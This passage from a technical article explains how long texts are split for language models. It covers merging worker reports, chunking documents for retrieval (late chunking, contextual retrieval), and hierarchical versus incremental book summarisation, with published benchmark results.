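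The three pieces above show the difficulty with the median. Their medians are 9, 8 and 6, and the median of those is 8, which happens to be the median of all nine numbers. If the 12 were a 7, the workers would still report 9, 8 and 6, but the correct answer would be 7.

Sending a few more numbers doesn't solve this in general. Craig Gidney (2014) explains why on his computer science blog. His argument is about programs that read a list once, but it applies equally to a worker's report. Suppose one worker has [2, 9, 14] and another piece contains two numbers that this worker can't see. If both are enormous, the median of all five is 14. If one is enormous and the other tiny, it is 9, and if both are tiny, it is 2. A report that works in every case must let the merge step recover all three numbers, so it has to hold as much information as the piece itself, even if the piece has a million numbers.

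The merge step can still find the exact median if the numbers take only a few values, such as ages in whole years, and each worker reports how many times each value occurs. Another option is to go through the material again. Munro and Paterson (1980), in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, studied a computer with little memory that reads a list from tape, much like a chain of workers with short notes. Finding the exact median of a million numbers in one pass requires storing about half a million of them. With two passes, the storage needed grows roughly with the square root of the list's length, and the square root of a million is only 1,000. The first pass finds two values that the median must lie between, and the second concentrates on the numbers between them. A manager with parallel workers could do the same by asking them a second question.

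An approximate answer can also be enough. In *Mergeable Summaries*, Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues call a type of summary mergeable if any two can be combined into one that covers all the data, without exceeding the original limits on size and error. They give a randomised method for approximate medians in which the maximum summary size depends on the permitted error but not on the amount of data. With a permitted error of 1%, the answer for a million numbers would be within 10,000 places of the true median in the sorted list. The fixed error limit matters most in a tree with many levels, because with some earlier methods the error grew at each merge, so a designer had to know the number of merges in advance.

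The same problem comes up with ordinary text. Suppose two workers each read half of a company's complaints. The first finds 50 about late delivery and 40 about damaged goods, and the second finds 50 about wrong sizes and 40 about damaged goods. Damage is the most common complaint overall, with 80, but neither worker would name it as the top one. Agarwal and colleagues show that a short list of counts, kept by suitable rules, is enough for a close estimate. With 99 counters and 10,000 complaints, the estimate for any one complaint is off by at most 100, even after merging. The guarantee assumes that the workers give the same complaint the same label.

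### When no formula gives the report

For most reading tasks, there is no proof that a particular report is enough, so someone has to judge what the merge step will need. In Xu and colleagues' system, the planner makes this judgement, and its instructions worked better than a simple set, both for finding a number and for answering multiple-choice questions. But the planner's instructions can still go wrong. In one of their examples, the question is about how people plan to dress for a master's graduation and has four possible answers. The planner told each worker to concentrate on one of the four without saying which, so all the workers could pick the same one and leave the merge step with nothing on the other three.

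*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one general report format. Each worker returns the relevant facts from its piece, its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score out of 5. A worker that finds nothing relevant returns a fixed phrase, which the merge step ignores. If the combined reports are too long for the context window, the system compresses them in groups before merging them, keeping the same format.

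The facts and reasoning help with severed dependencies, because a fact that doesn't answer the question by itself may do so when combined with a fact from another piece. When workers return contradictory answers, the confidence scores help resolve the conflict. Workers might use the scale differently, so the instructions include an example about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points because the text states it. "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0. By this standard, the invented marriage proposal in the Austen summary would get a middling score, because the passage mentioned only a hand. A worker whose piece plainly stated that the man wanted a dance would give that answer a 5, and the higher score would be a reason to choose it in the merge step.

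Zhou and colleagues tested the system on texts that averaged more than 100,000 tokens, using Llama 3 70B with a window of only 8,000. They then removed parts of the report to see what mattered:

| Version | Finding a number | English tasks | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 91.4 | 41.2 | 99.6 |
| Without the calibrated confidence scores | 90.0 | 39.2 | 96.0 |
| Without the structured report either | 56.0 | 25.9 | 97.1 |

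The confidence scores helped a little on every task. The structured report helped much more with finding a number and with the English tasks, where the merge step often has to combine evidence. It made no difference to retrieval, where one piece usually holds the whole answer.

One of the English tasks was naming a masked speaker. Cutting the script hadn't helped with this task in Xu and colleagues' tests, but with this report, it raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen2-72B, from 23% to 46.5%. Some of the loss that seems to come from the cut may therefore come from asking the workers for too little. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different models and Zhou and colleagues had two people mark this task by hand. Their method also made Qwen2-72B worse at finding a number, where it scored 59.7 with the whole list and 54.3 with the divided one.

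A confidence score can reflect only how well a piece supports an answer. Suppose Ann runs the factory in an early chapter and Ben runs it in a later one. Both workers can correctly give their answers 5 points, and the merge step can't choose between them unless the reports also include when each answer was true. For a question about the present, the order of the chapters may be more useful than either score.

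### Passing results between subtasks

All these reports go to a merge step after the workers have finished. But sometimes a worker needs another worker's result before it can start. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) let a model write these dependencies into the subtasks. The model labels every subtask, and one subtask can use another's label in place of a result that doesn't exist yet. A scheduler, an ordinary program that decides the order of work, waits for the result and replaces the label with it.

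In one of the paper's examples, the task is to replace each name in the list Lucy, Abdou, Olivier with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The first subtask is to replace the names, and the second is to reverse the result. The model divides the first subtask further, so that three workers each count the letters in one name and a fourth adds one to each count. The three counts can run at the same time, but the fourth worker has to wait for them, and the worker that reverses the list has to wait for the fourth. The reversing worker gets "Reverse the list" and the numbers 5, 6 and 8, and doesn't need the names. The merge step then takes the first two items of the reversed list, 8 and 6.

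In this method, the workers don't see the original problem or the other subtasks, so the model that divides the work must write everything a worker needs into its subtask description. This keeps the inputs short, but if the model omits a detail, only the merge step can supply it.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 70B on a similar task, in which the model replaces each word in a list with its length and then reverses the list. On short lists, ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a vote over several attempts did better. The divided method began to do better somewhere between five and seven words and continued to do so up to 20, the longest lists they tried. They did not test a version of their method without links between subtasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from passing results between them.

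They also work out when dividing a problem can help. They assume the final answer is right only if the division, the merge and every subtask are right, so the chance of success is the product of their individual chances. Suppose a model divides a problem correctly 95% of the time and merges the results correctly 90% of the time. Even if the workers make no mistakes, the chance of success is 85.5%, so dividing can't help with a problem that the model already solves 86% of the time. For dividing to help, each subtask must also be easier than the whole problem.

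The merge step can sometimes rescue a failed subtask. If the model writes a link incorrectly, the scheduler may not recognise it, and a worker may be told to reverse a list without receiving the list. At the merge step, the model gets the original problem as well as the subtasks and their results, so it can notice the gap. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that in these cases the model tried to solve the whole problem itself. That works for a list of seven words, but not when the problem is too large for one worker.

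### Dependencies that nobody listed

The method described at the start of this section requires a list of dependencies, and often nobody can write one before doing the work. For example, a reader may not learn that a remark in chapter two matters until chapter twenty. Some problems resist division altogether, and Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues mention the natural sciences in particular. Simon raised a more general doubt, that complex systems may seem to fall into neat parts either because they are built that way or because people fail to notice the connections that don't fit. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth. He also warned that an outline has no place for links between a detail in one part and a detail in another, so someone who plans the cuts from a table of contents will tend to miss them.

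One remedy is to run the system on a few examples and look at what goes wrong. Xu and colleagues gave their planner the cases the system got wrong and let it revise its instructions. They did this only once, because too many rounds can produce instructions that work only for those cases. The method requires examples with known answers, and it finds only the dependencies that matter in those examples.

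Another difficulty is that the weights depend on the question. Suppose a new question about the same four passages makes A–B worth 1 and B–C worth 5 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Cutting after A now severs a total weight of 3, cutting after B severs 7, and cutting after C severs 6. The cut after B, which was best for the old question, is now the worst.

The information a report must contain can change in the same way when the material changes. Gray and colleagues give the example of a stored maximum. When someone adds a number, the program can keep the maximum correct by comparing the two. When someone deletes the largest number, the program has to go back to the original data to find the next largest. People who cut a collection once and use it for years, such as builders of search systems, have to choose the boundaries before they know the questions.

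## Cutting documents for search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds the parts of a document collection that bear on a question, so that a language model can answer without reading everything. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the usual steps. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and gives the language model the chunks with the nearest vectors, perhaps 20 of them.

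Many systems also search for exact words, using a ranking formula called BM25. For a question about "Error code TS-999", a vector search may return only general text about error codes, while a word search finds passages that contain "TS-999".

A badly placed boundary can make a chunk harder to find and harder to understand. Suppose a cut falls just below the column headings of a storage price list, so that the next chunk starts "1–20, £9, £14". Nothing in that chunk mentions prices or storage, so a search for storage prices may miss it. If the search does find it, the model has to guess what the £14 is for. Most chunks in a search system never reach the model, whereas every piece reaches a worker when a system divides a whole text among workers.

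### One contract, four cuts

This invented contract is between Finch, a bakery, and a cold store. It has 56 words, with blank lines after lines 2 and 6.

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | **Definitions** |
| 2 | "Peak Season" means 1 November to 15 January. |
| 3 | **Storage charges** |
| 4 | Pallets stored / Weekly price per pallet / Peak Season price |
| 5 | 1–20 / £9 / £14 |
| 6 | 21 or more / £7 / £11 |
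| 7 | **Cancellation** |
| 8 | Finch may cancel this agreement by giving 30 days' notice. |
| 9 | It must then collect its pallets within seven days. |
| 10 | No cancellation may take effect during Peak Season. |

Four ways of cutting it give these results:

| Cut | Chunks, by line | What gets separated |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 words | 1–4; 5–8 and "It"; the rest of 9, and 10 | Prices from column headings, pronoun from noun, rule from exception, term from definition |
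| At paragraphs, then sentences | 1–2; 3–6; 7–9; 10 | Rule from exception, term from definition |
| Where the meaning shifts | 1–4; 5–6; 7–10 | Prices from column headings, term from definition |
| At headings | 1–2; 3–6; 7–10 | Term from definition |

The fixed-length cut produces all four typical failures. Its last chunk starts "must then collect its pallets", with the subject cut off. Its second chunk includes the right to cancel but not the exception. If someone asks whether Finch can cancel in December, that chunk is a good match, because it mentions Finch and cancelling. A model that reads only that chunk will answer yes. The chunk with the exception doesn't mention Finch, and if the cold store has hundreds of similar contracts, hundreds of chunks will look almost the same.

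The second method keeps a paragraph whole if it has at most 20 words. It splits longer paragraphs into sentences and packs these into chunks of up to 20 words. This keeps the price list in one chunk and puts "It" back in the same chunk as Finch. But the cancellation paragraph has 28 words with its heading, so it gets split and the exception ends up in a chunk by itself.

Cutting at headings keeps the exception with the rule, but only by allowing a 28-word chunk. In a real contract, a section can run for pages and need further cuts. Even in this short example, a model given only the cancellation section can't determine whether December is in Peak Season. Every method separates the definition from at least one place where it is needed, because the term appears in two different sections.

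### How a program finds a shift in meaning

The measurements behind the meaning-based cut in the table are invented, but the methods are real. *TextTiling* (Hearst, 1997), one of the earliest, looks for places where the vocabulary changes. It first drops common words such as "the" and reduces the others to their roots, so that "pallets" counts as "pallet". It then divides the text into sequences of 20 words and, at each gap between sequences, compares the ten before with the ten after.

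The comparison uses the number of times each word occurs on either side. If *a* and *b* are a word's counts before and after the gap, the similarity is

Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where each sum covers all the words. Suppose the text before the gap contains "pallet" three times and "price" four times, and the text after it contains "pallet" three times and "notice" four times. Only "pallet" occurs on both sides, so the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. Identical vocabulary would give 1, and no shared words would give 0.

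The program smooths these scores slightly and looks for valleys. The depth of a valley is the rise in score to the nearest peak on its left plus the rise to the nearest peak on its right. If those peaks are 0.70 and 0.60, a gap that scores 0.36 has a depth of 0.34 + 0.24, or 0.58. The program puts boundaries at the deepest valleys and moves each to a nearby paragraph break. The cutoff for depth depends on the document. In the stricter version, it is the average depth minus half a standard deviation.

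Hearst compared the program's boundaries with those that seven readers marked in 12 magazine articles. The program did better than random placement but usually worse than the readers, who didn't fully agree with one another. It did especially badly on a chatty article about office politics, because the quotations used different vocabulary from the text around them. The test didn't measure whether these boundaries improved search. The Finch contract is too short for this method because it wouldn't fill even one of the 200-word blocks.

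Newer systems compare vectors of neighbouring sentences instead of counting words, so they can match "cancel" with "end the agreement". They cut where the distance between two neighbours is large. For the contract, suppose the distance is 0.60 between the column headings and the first row of prices, 0.75 between the last row and the cancellation rule, and at most 0.40 everywhere else. A threshold of 0.50 then gives the chunks in the table. The cut above the prices is a mistake because it separates them from their headings. It happens because a row of numbers can look like a new subject. One common setting cuts at the largest 5% of the distances in a document, so even a document on a single subject gets some cuts.

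### Whether better boundaries improve search

In *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, Qu, Bao and Tu (2024) challenged the popularity of cutting documents by meaning. They compared chunks of a fixed number of sentences with chunks made by two meaning-based methods. One method used the distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences to decide where to cut. The other grouped sentences by both meaning and position, so it could in principle put a definition in the same chunk as a distant sentence that uses it.

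Qu and colleagues first tested how well each method found the right documents, using a score that rewards finding relevant documents and penalises returning irrelevant ones. Fixed-size chunks did best on all four collections of ordinary documents, by 0.2 to 3.2 points out of 100. Cutting by sentence distance did much better on some artificial documents that they made by joining short, unrelated texts. On one such collection it scored 64, compared with 44 for fixed-size chunks. Cutting by meaning may therefore suit a file of assorted letters better than a report on one subject. In a further test, a language model wrote answers of almost the same quality from the chunks produced by all three methods.

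These fixed-size chunks never split a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that cutting in mid-sentence is harmless. But later studies with chunks of a fixed number of tokens mostly point the same way. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, tested six methods with four embedding models. The scores with one of these models, Jina-v3, were:

| Method | Finding documents in a collection | Finding a passage in a book |
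|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.495 | 0.457 |
| 256 tokens | 0.485 | 0.435 |
| Five sentences | 0.472 | 0.388 |
| Sentence distances | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Topic shifts chosen by a language model | 0.469 | 0.564 |
| Text rewritten as single facts | 0.389 | 0.418 |

Higher scores are better, but the two columns use different scales. For finding documents, cutting at paragraphs did slightly better than cutting at fixed lengths, and both beat the more elaborate methods. Many of the documents were probably too short to need cutting, so cutting at paragraphs may have done well partly because it left them whole. For finding a passage in a book, the boundaries chosen by a language model were clearly best. Some of that advantage may come from chunk size, because any overlap with the right paragraph counted as correct and longer chunks are more likely to overlap it. The language model method was also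 slow, handling about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for cutting at paragraphs.

In larger collections, cutting by meaning can work worse than cutting at a fixed length. In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents with three embedding models and checked whether the relevant documents were among the first 100 results. Searches using fixed chunks of 512 tokens found 4 to 9 percentage points more of them than searches using chunks based on sentence distances. On another collection of a million documents, the gap was at most 1.5 points.

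*Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that some elaborate methods scored higher than fixed-size chunks, although fixed-size chunks were competitive and by far the fastest to make. Rewriting text as single facts was among the best methods in that study, but it was the worst at finding documents in the tests by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. The kind of question could explain some of the disagreement, since a single fact may be enough to answer a question about a date but not one about an argument.

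One argument for cutting documents at their headings is that it produces fewer chunks and faster searches. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), cutting by structure produced 911 chunks, compared with 4,014 when cutting at a fixed size and 10,685 when cutting by meaning. Searches took an average of 431 milliseconds with the structural chunks, 510 with the fixed-size ones and 846 with the meaning-based ones. But the structural chunks were larger, so the model has to process more text for each chunk the search returns.

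Boundaries also affect how much must be recomputed when a collection is updated. If someone adds a sentence near the start of a document, every later fixed-length boundary moves, and the system has to compute new vectors for all those chunks. Paragraph boundaries mostly stay in the same place. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) measured this on successive versions of English articles. An average revision required new vectors for 57% of the text with fixed-length chunks and 38% with chunks cut at paragraph breaks first. Search was about equally good at finding the evidence for questions with each kind of chunk.

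Overlap, in which neighboring chunks repeat some of the same text, helped little. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found no measurable benefit. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, an overlap of 32 tokens lowered the share of evidence found in English articles by 3.0 percentage points, and an overlap of 64 tokens lowered it by 3.9, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Overlap separates fewer passages from the text they depend on, but the search can return only a limited amount of text, and the repeated words use up some of it.

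Many of these tests would also miss the failure in the Finch contract. Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it returned any chunk from the correct document, so a search that found the right to cancel but missed the exception would still count as a success. Qu and colleagues came closer to measuring this failure in a second test, which counted how many of the sentences needed for an answer were in the returned chunks. The three methods scored nearly the same on most collections. The largest gap between sentence distances and fixed-size chunks was still small, at 19.8 to 18.2, on a collection whose answers depend on conditions. Both methods missed much of what those answers needed.

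### Late chunking

A system can supply the information that a boundary cuts off instead of looking for a better boundary. Günther, Mohr and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Late Chunking* (2024). An embedding model computes a vector for each token based on the token and its surrounding text, and many models then average these into one vector for the whole input. Ordinarily, the system cuts the document first and runs the model on each chunk separately, so the token vectors in one chunk can't reflect anything in another.

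Late chunking reverses the order:

1. Choose the boundaries by any method, but don't cut yet.
2. Run the embedding model on the whole document to get a vector for every token.
3. Average the token vectors between each pair of boundaries to get one vector per chunk.

The paper's example is an encyclopedia article about Berlin. Its second sentence begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" and never names the city. When the model processed that sentence alone, the sentence's similarity to the word "Berlin" was 0.71. Late chunking raised it to 0.82, almost as high as the score for the sentence that names Berlin. In the Finch contract, the vector for line 9 could similarly reflect that "It" means Finch.

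Günther and colleagues tested this method on four collections with three embedding models. The average score rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on how they chose the boundaries. The method needs no extra training or additional language model. The embedding models could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, so they processed longer documents in large overlapping blocks.

Late chunking did not help when the researchers hid a short piece of information in a long text, because the surrounding text was unrelated to it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem when searching within a single book. Late chunking lowered the average score of every model they tested, by between 4% and 53%. They suggest that it makes the vectors of chunks from the same book too similar. Knowing that a chunk comes from *Pride and Prejudice* helps a search system distinguish it from chunks of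 other books, but not from the rest of the novel. Late chunking usually helped when they searched for documents in a collection, except when they cut at paragraphs. In that case it changed the average by about 0.1% at most, as one would expect if most of the documents had only one paragraph.

Late chunking changes only the vectors. The language model still receives the original text of the chunk, which may include "It must then collect its pallets" without identifying who must collect them.

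### Contextual retrieval

Anthropic's method, contextual retrieval, uses a language model to write a short note for each chunk, usually 50 to 100 tokens long. The model gets the whole document and the chunk, and describes how the chunk fits into the document. The system puts the note in front of the chunk, then computes a vector for the combined text and indexes its words. In Anthropic's example, a chunk contains only "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The note identifies the source as a filing on ACME Corp's performance in the second quarter of 2023 and gives the previous quarter's revenue, $314 million. If the system also passes the note to the model that answers the question, the note can help that model understand the chunk, as well as helping the system find it.

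Anthropic tested the method on computer code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how often relevant material was missing from the first 20 chunks:

| System | Missing |
|---|---|
| Vectors alone | 5.7% |
| With notes | 3.7% |
| With notes and word search | 2.9% |
| With notes, word search and reranking | 1.9% |

The company says that contextual retrieval cuts failures by 49%, or by 67% with reranking, in which another model rescores the first results and keeps the best. Only the first step, a 35% reduction, shows the effect of the notes alone, because word search and reranking also help without the notes.

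The notes are expensive because the model has to process the whole document for each one. If an 8,000-token document is cut into 800-token chunks, the model has to process it ten times. Caching reduces this cost by storing the processed document for reuse. With caching, Anthropic put the one-time cost at $1.02 per million document tokens, using a small model from 2024.

### Comparing the repairs

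*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) argues that ordinary search tests underrate both methods, because most of their chunks make sense by themselves. Its authors built a test in which chunks need information from elsewhere. For the football and geography tasks, they removed explicit mentions of each document's subject from every chunk except the first. For the insurance task, they wrote questions that are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the document is organised. These are some of the scores, out of 100, with the same embedding model:

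| Task | Separate chunks | Late chunking | Generated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 19.1 | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| Geography | 56.2 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Insurance | 12.4 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Covid research | 61.7 | 40.0 | 60.7 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 52.0 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| Milliseconds per document | 18 | 16 | 1,891 |

Late chunking did as well as the notes when the missing information was the name of a person or place. The notes were far better on the insurance document, probably because a note can state which section a chunk belongs to. That task has only one document and 120 questions, so the perfect score on it is weak evidence about other documents. The Covid questions mostly matched technical terms in the chunk itself, and late chunking made the results on them worse by mixing in irrelevant context. Training an embedding model for late chunking raised its average from 61.0 to 75.6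 without making it slower, though the model became slightly worse at ordinary search.

The gains mostly disappeared on collections that nobody had altered to remove context. Caspari and colleagues found that the two methods rarely beat simpler ones by a significant margin. On a million web documents, the share of the right documents that late chunking found was about 6 to 9 percentage points lower than with plain fixed-size chunks. The notes did about as well as plain chunks on the collections where the researchers could afford to test them. The researchers estimated that writing notes for just 10,000 documents through a commercial service would cost $9.60 to $14.73, before any savings from caching.

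Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, concluded that contextual retrieval preserves meaning better than late chunking but takes more computing power. They tested contextual retrieval on only 50 questions and about 300 documents, and they combined it with word search and reranking, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the notes added to each chunk. They saw no notable difference in the quality of the final answers.

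A cheaper option, which needs no language model, is to put the document's title in front of each chunk. This worked well in most of the settings that Caspari and colleagues tested. Adding a summary of the document often got more of the right documents into the first ten results than adding the title did, but the difference was rarely significant. Anthropic had seen very limited gains from general summaries, though on different documents.

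A title such as "Finch storage agreement" would help a search distinguish the Finch contract's chunks from those of other customers' contracts, but it wouldn't give the dates of Peak Season. A generated note might include them, but Anthropic's published instruction is only for a short context to improve search, so the note could easily leave them out. Anthropic suggests adapting the instruction to the material, for example by including a glossary of terms defined in other documents. With a contract this short, it would be simpler to copy line 2 into every chunk that mentions Peak Season.

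## Cutting a book to summarise it

A summary, unlike a search, has to take account of the whole text. Summarising a book in pieces therefore means getting something useful from every piece, then fitting hundreds of results into a page or two. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses the two usual procedures for books longer than a model's context window.

### Merging and updating

*Hierarchical merging* is a tree:

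1. Cut the book into pieces and summarise each one.
2. Join neighbouring summaries until they reach a set length, then summarise the result.
3. Repeat step 2 with the new summaries until only one remains.

*Incremental updating* is a chain:

1. Summarise the first piece.
2. Give the model this summary and the next piece, and ask it to revise the summary to cover both.
3. If the summary has grown beyond a set length, ask the model to compress it.
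4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the book.

Hierarchical merging tends to lose the links between pieces. The model summarises chapter 20 without chapter 1 in its input, so it may lack the information needed to identify a character or explain why a letter matters. Context carried over from earlier pieces helps only if it includes the relevant facts.

With incremental updating, the model always has a summary of the story so far, but early events have to survive every later revision. A book of 190,000 tokens makes 93 pieces of 2,048 tokens, so a fact from the first piece goes through 92 revisions. If each revision had a 99% chance of keeping it, the fact would reach the final summary only 40% of the time. In a tree, the same fact might go through only four rounds of summarising, but each round discards most of its input, so it is much more likely to drop the fact. Updating is also harder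 for the model, which has to decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary.

### OpenAI's tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues built the version of hierarchical merging that later researchers adapted. Their trees had roughly these dimensions:

| Level | Input to each summary | Longest summary | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
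| Second | 10–13 summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens | A few |

Most trees had four levels and reduced about 120,000 tokens to at most 384, or one token in every 300. For each section, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for example, it had the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. The whole-book summaries also got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues expected this, because the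 final summary contains the errors from every level below it.

Another of their tests shows how much the last merge loses. A second model answered questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct ones when it had the summaries from just below the top of the tree, and 18.5 when it had only the final summary. Some of that difference comes from having more text.

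The model could keep more of what a question needed if its instructions included the question. In an informal check of 100 questions, the researchers included the question at every step of the tree, and 29 of the final summaries contained a correct answer, compared with 10 when the question was left out. But this method requires summarising the whole book again for each new question.

The position of the cuts also affected what a reader learned about a book. When Wu and colleagues shifted the boundaries at random while keeping the pieces about the same size, the summaries changed significantly, even with the model on its least random setting.

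Readers complained most that the model confused characters. It attributed actions to the wrong people, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the main character the name of a minor character or even of the author. Wu and colleagues thought that joining summaries probably made this worse. Suppose one summary ends with "Tom leaves for London" and the next, from a chapter about Tom's brother, begins with "He marries Anna". Each is correct by itself, but merging them will probably produce a summary in which Tom marries Anna.

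The next complaint was that the model often missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Non-fiction still did better than fiction overall, and all six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings. This is possibly because a chapter of history depends less on the other chapters than a chapter of a novel does, but six books are too few to be sure.

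### Clues and themes that no summary keeps

Wu and colleagues describe two kinds of loss that summarising each piece better wouldn't prevent. One is the loss of details that matter only later, as in a mystery. Suppose a gardener borrows a ladder in chapter 2, and in chapter 20 the detective realises that the murderer climbed in through a window. A good summary of chapter 2 would leave out the ladder. By chapter 20 no summary mentions it, so the final summary can't explain how the detective solved the case.

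Carried context doesn't help here because it only moves forward through the book, and the worker on chapter 2 would need information from chapter 20. Incremental updating has the same problem, since the running summary would probably have dropped the ladder long before chapter 20. A second pass could fix it, as it did for the median. After reading to the end, the system could go back to the early chapters and look for anything connected with the window, though this roughly doubles the reading.

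The other loss is of themes that build up from many small hints. A wife looks away when her husband speaks, forgets his birthday and later stays an extra week with her sister. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so her growing resentment may be a main subject of the novel and appear nowhere in the tree. Moving the boundaries can't solve this, because the theme runs through the whole book. Asking every worker to report on the marriage would solve it, but someone would have to know in advance that the marriage mattered.

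Such losses were hard to notice because raters compared each summary only with its direct input. At the third level, that input was about eight summaries covering some 50,000 tokens of the book. If those summaries omitted the ladder, the rater had no way to know about it. If two of them contradicted each other, the rater couldn't tell which was right. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters and the model consult the book when needed, but the model's context window was too short and the raters' work would have been harder.

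This affected training as well as evaluation. The model learned from people's judgements of individual subtasks, so the reward for a summary low in the tree did not depend on how it affected the summaries above it. Training did not discourage omissions that seemed reasonable within one chapter but spoiled the summary of the book.

### Which procedure reads better

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared the two procedures on 100 books published within the previous year. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways, in pieces of 4,096 tokens. Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without having the books, marked anything confusing and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 problems in the summaries made by updating and 353 in those made by merging. Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types:

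| Problem | Per 100 sentences, updating | Per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, place or object | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event without its key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Detail that adds nothing to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

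The most common problems are omissions, and many seem to occur because a cut separated a passage from information it depends on. In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a movement called Arrivalism, and the proofreader asked who the man was. Contradictions are the only type of problem on which merging did no better. In one case, a proofreader asked how the hero could marry his brother to a woman who seemed to be their mother.

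Since this kind of reading is expensive, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight problems. The resulting measure, BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences in which it finds none. When people checked the marked problems, they agreed with 78% of GPT-4's and 80% of the proofreaders'. The scores for several models were:

| Model | Piece size in tokens | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
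| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Larger pieces barely affected merging but removed the disadvantage of updating. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, an average book in this collection needs two revisions instead of 92, so the model has far fewer chances to damage the summary.

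People don't always prefer the summary with the higher score. When the proofreaders compared GPT-4's two summaries of the same book, they preferred the updated one for detail, by 83% to 11%. They preferred the merged one for structure, by 59% to 35%, and overall by a narrower 54% to 44%. Someone who wants to know what happens in a book may reasonably choose updating and put up with some confusing sentences.

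BooookScore also can't detect large omissions or false statements that read smoothly, such as the marriage proposal invented for Austen's heroine, because neither GPT-4 nor the proofreaders compare the summary with the book. *A History of Burning* follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Claude 2 summarised it in pieces of 88,000 tokens, which made the summary easier to follow than smaller pieces did, but it left out the whole story of the first generation, concentrated on the end of the book, and named the wrong woman as one character's mother.

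### Giving the merge step the original text

A merge step that sees only summaries has no way to correct them. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, therefore passed some of the original text up the tree. They tried three ways of choosing it:

- A separate program, trained to recognise important sentences, extracts them from each piece.
- A word search uses the summary of a piece as a query and retrieves the passages that match it best.
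- The model cites numbered passages as it writes each summary, and the system keeps those it cites most.

The merge step then received either the chosen text alongside the summaries or the chosen text alone. Ou and Lapata tested these versions on 151 sets of American court documents and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens, using pieces of 8,000 tokens. One of their measures breaks each summary into separate facts and compares them with the facts in an expert's summary, penalising both unsupported facts and missing ones. The scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B were:

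| What the merge step received | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 25.4 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 21.8 |

Adding original text to the summaries raised the score for books by two to three points, as long as the model didn't have to choose the text by citing it. Replacing the summaries with original text nearly halved the score. A passage from a novel spends many words on one event, or on a casual conversation, so a merge step that gets only passages has fewer events to work from. When Ou and Lapata gave a smaller model four times as much room for passages in the merge step, its score on books rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still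 below the 38.4 it reached with summaries and passages together.

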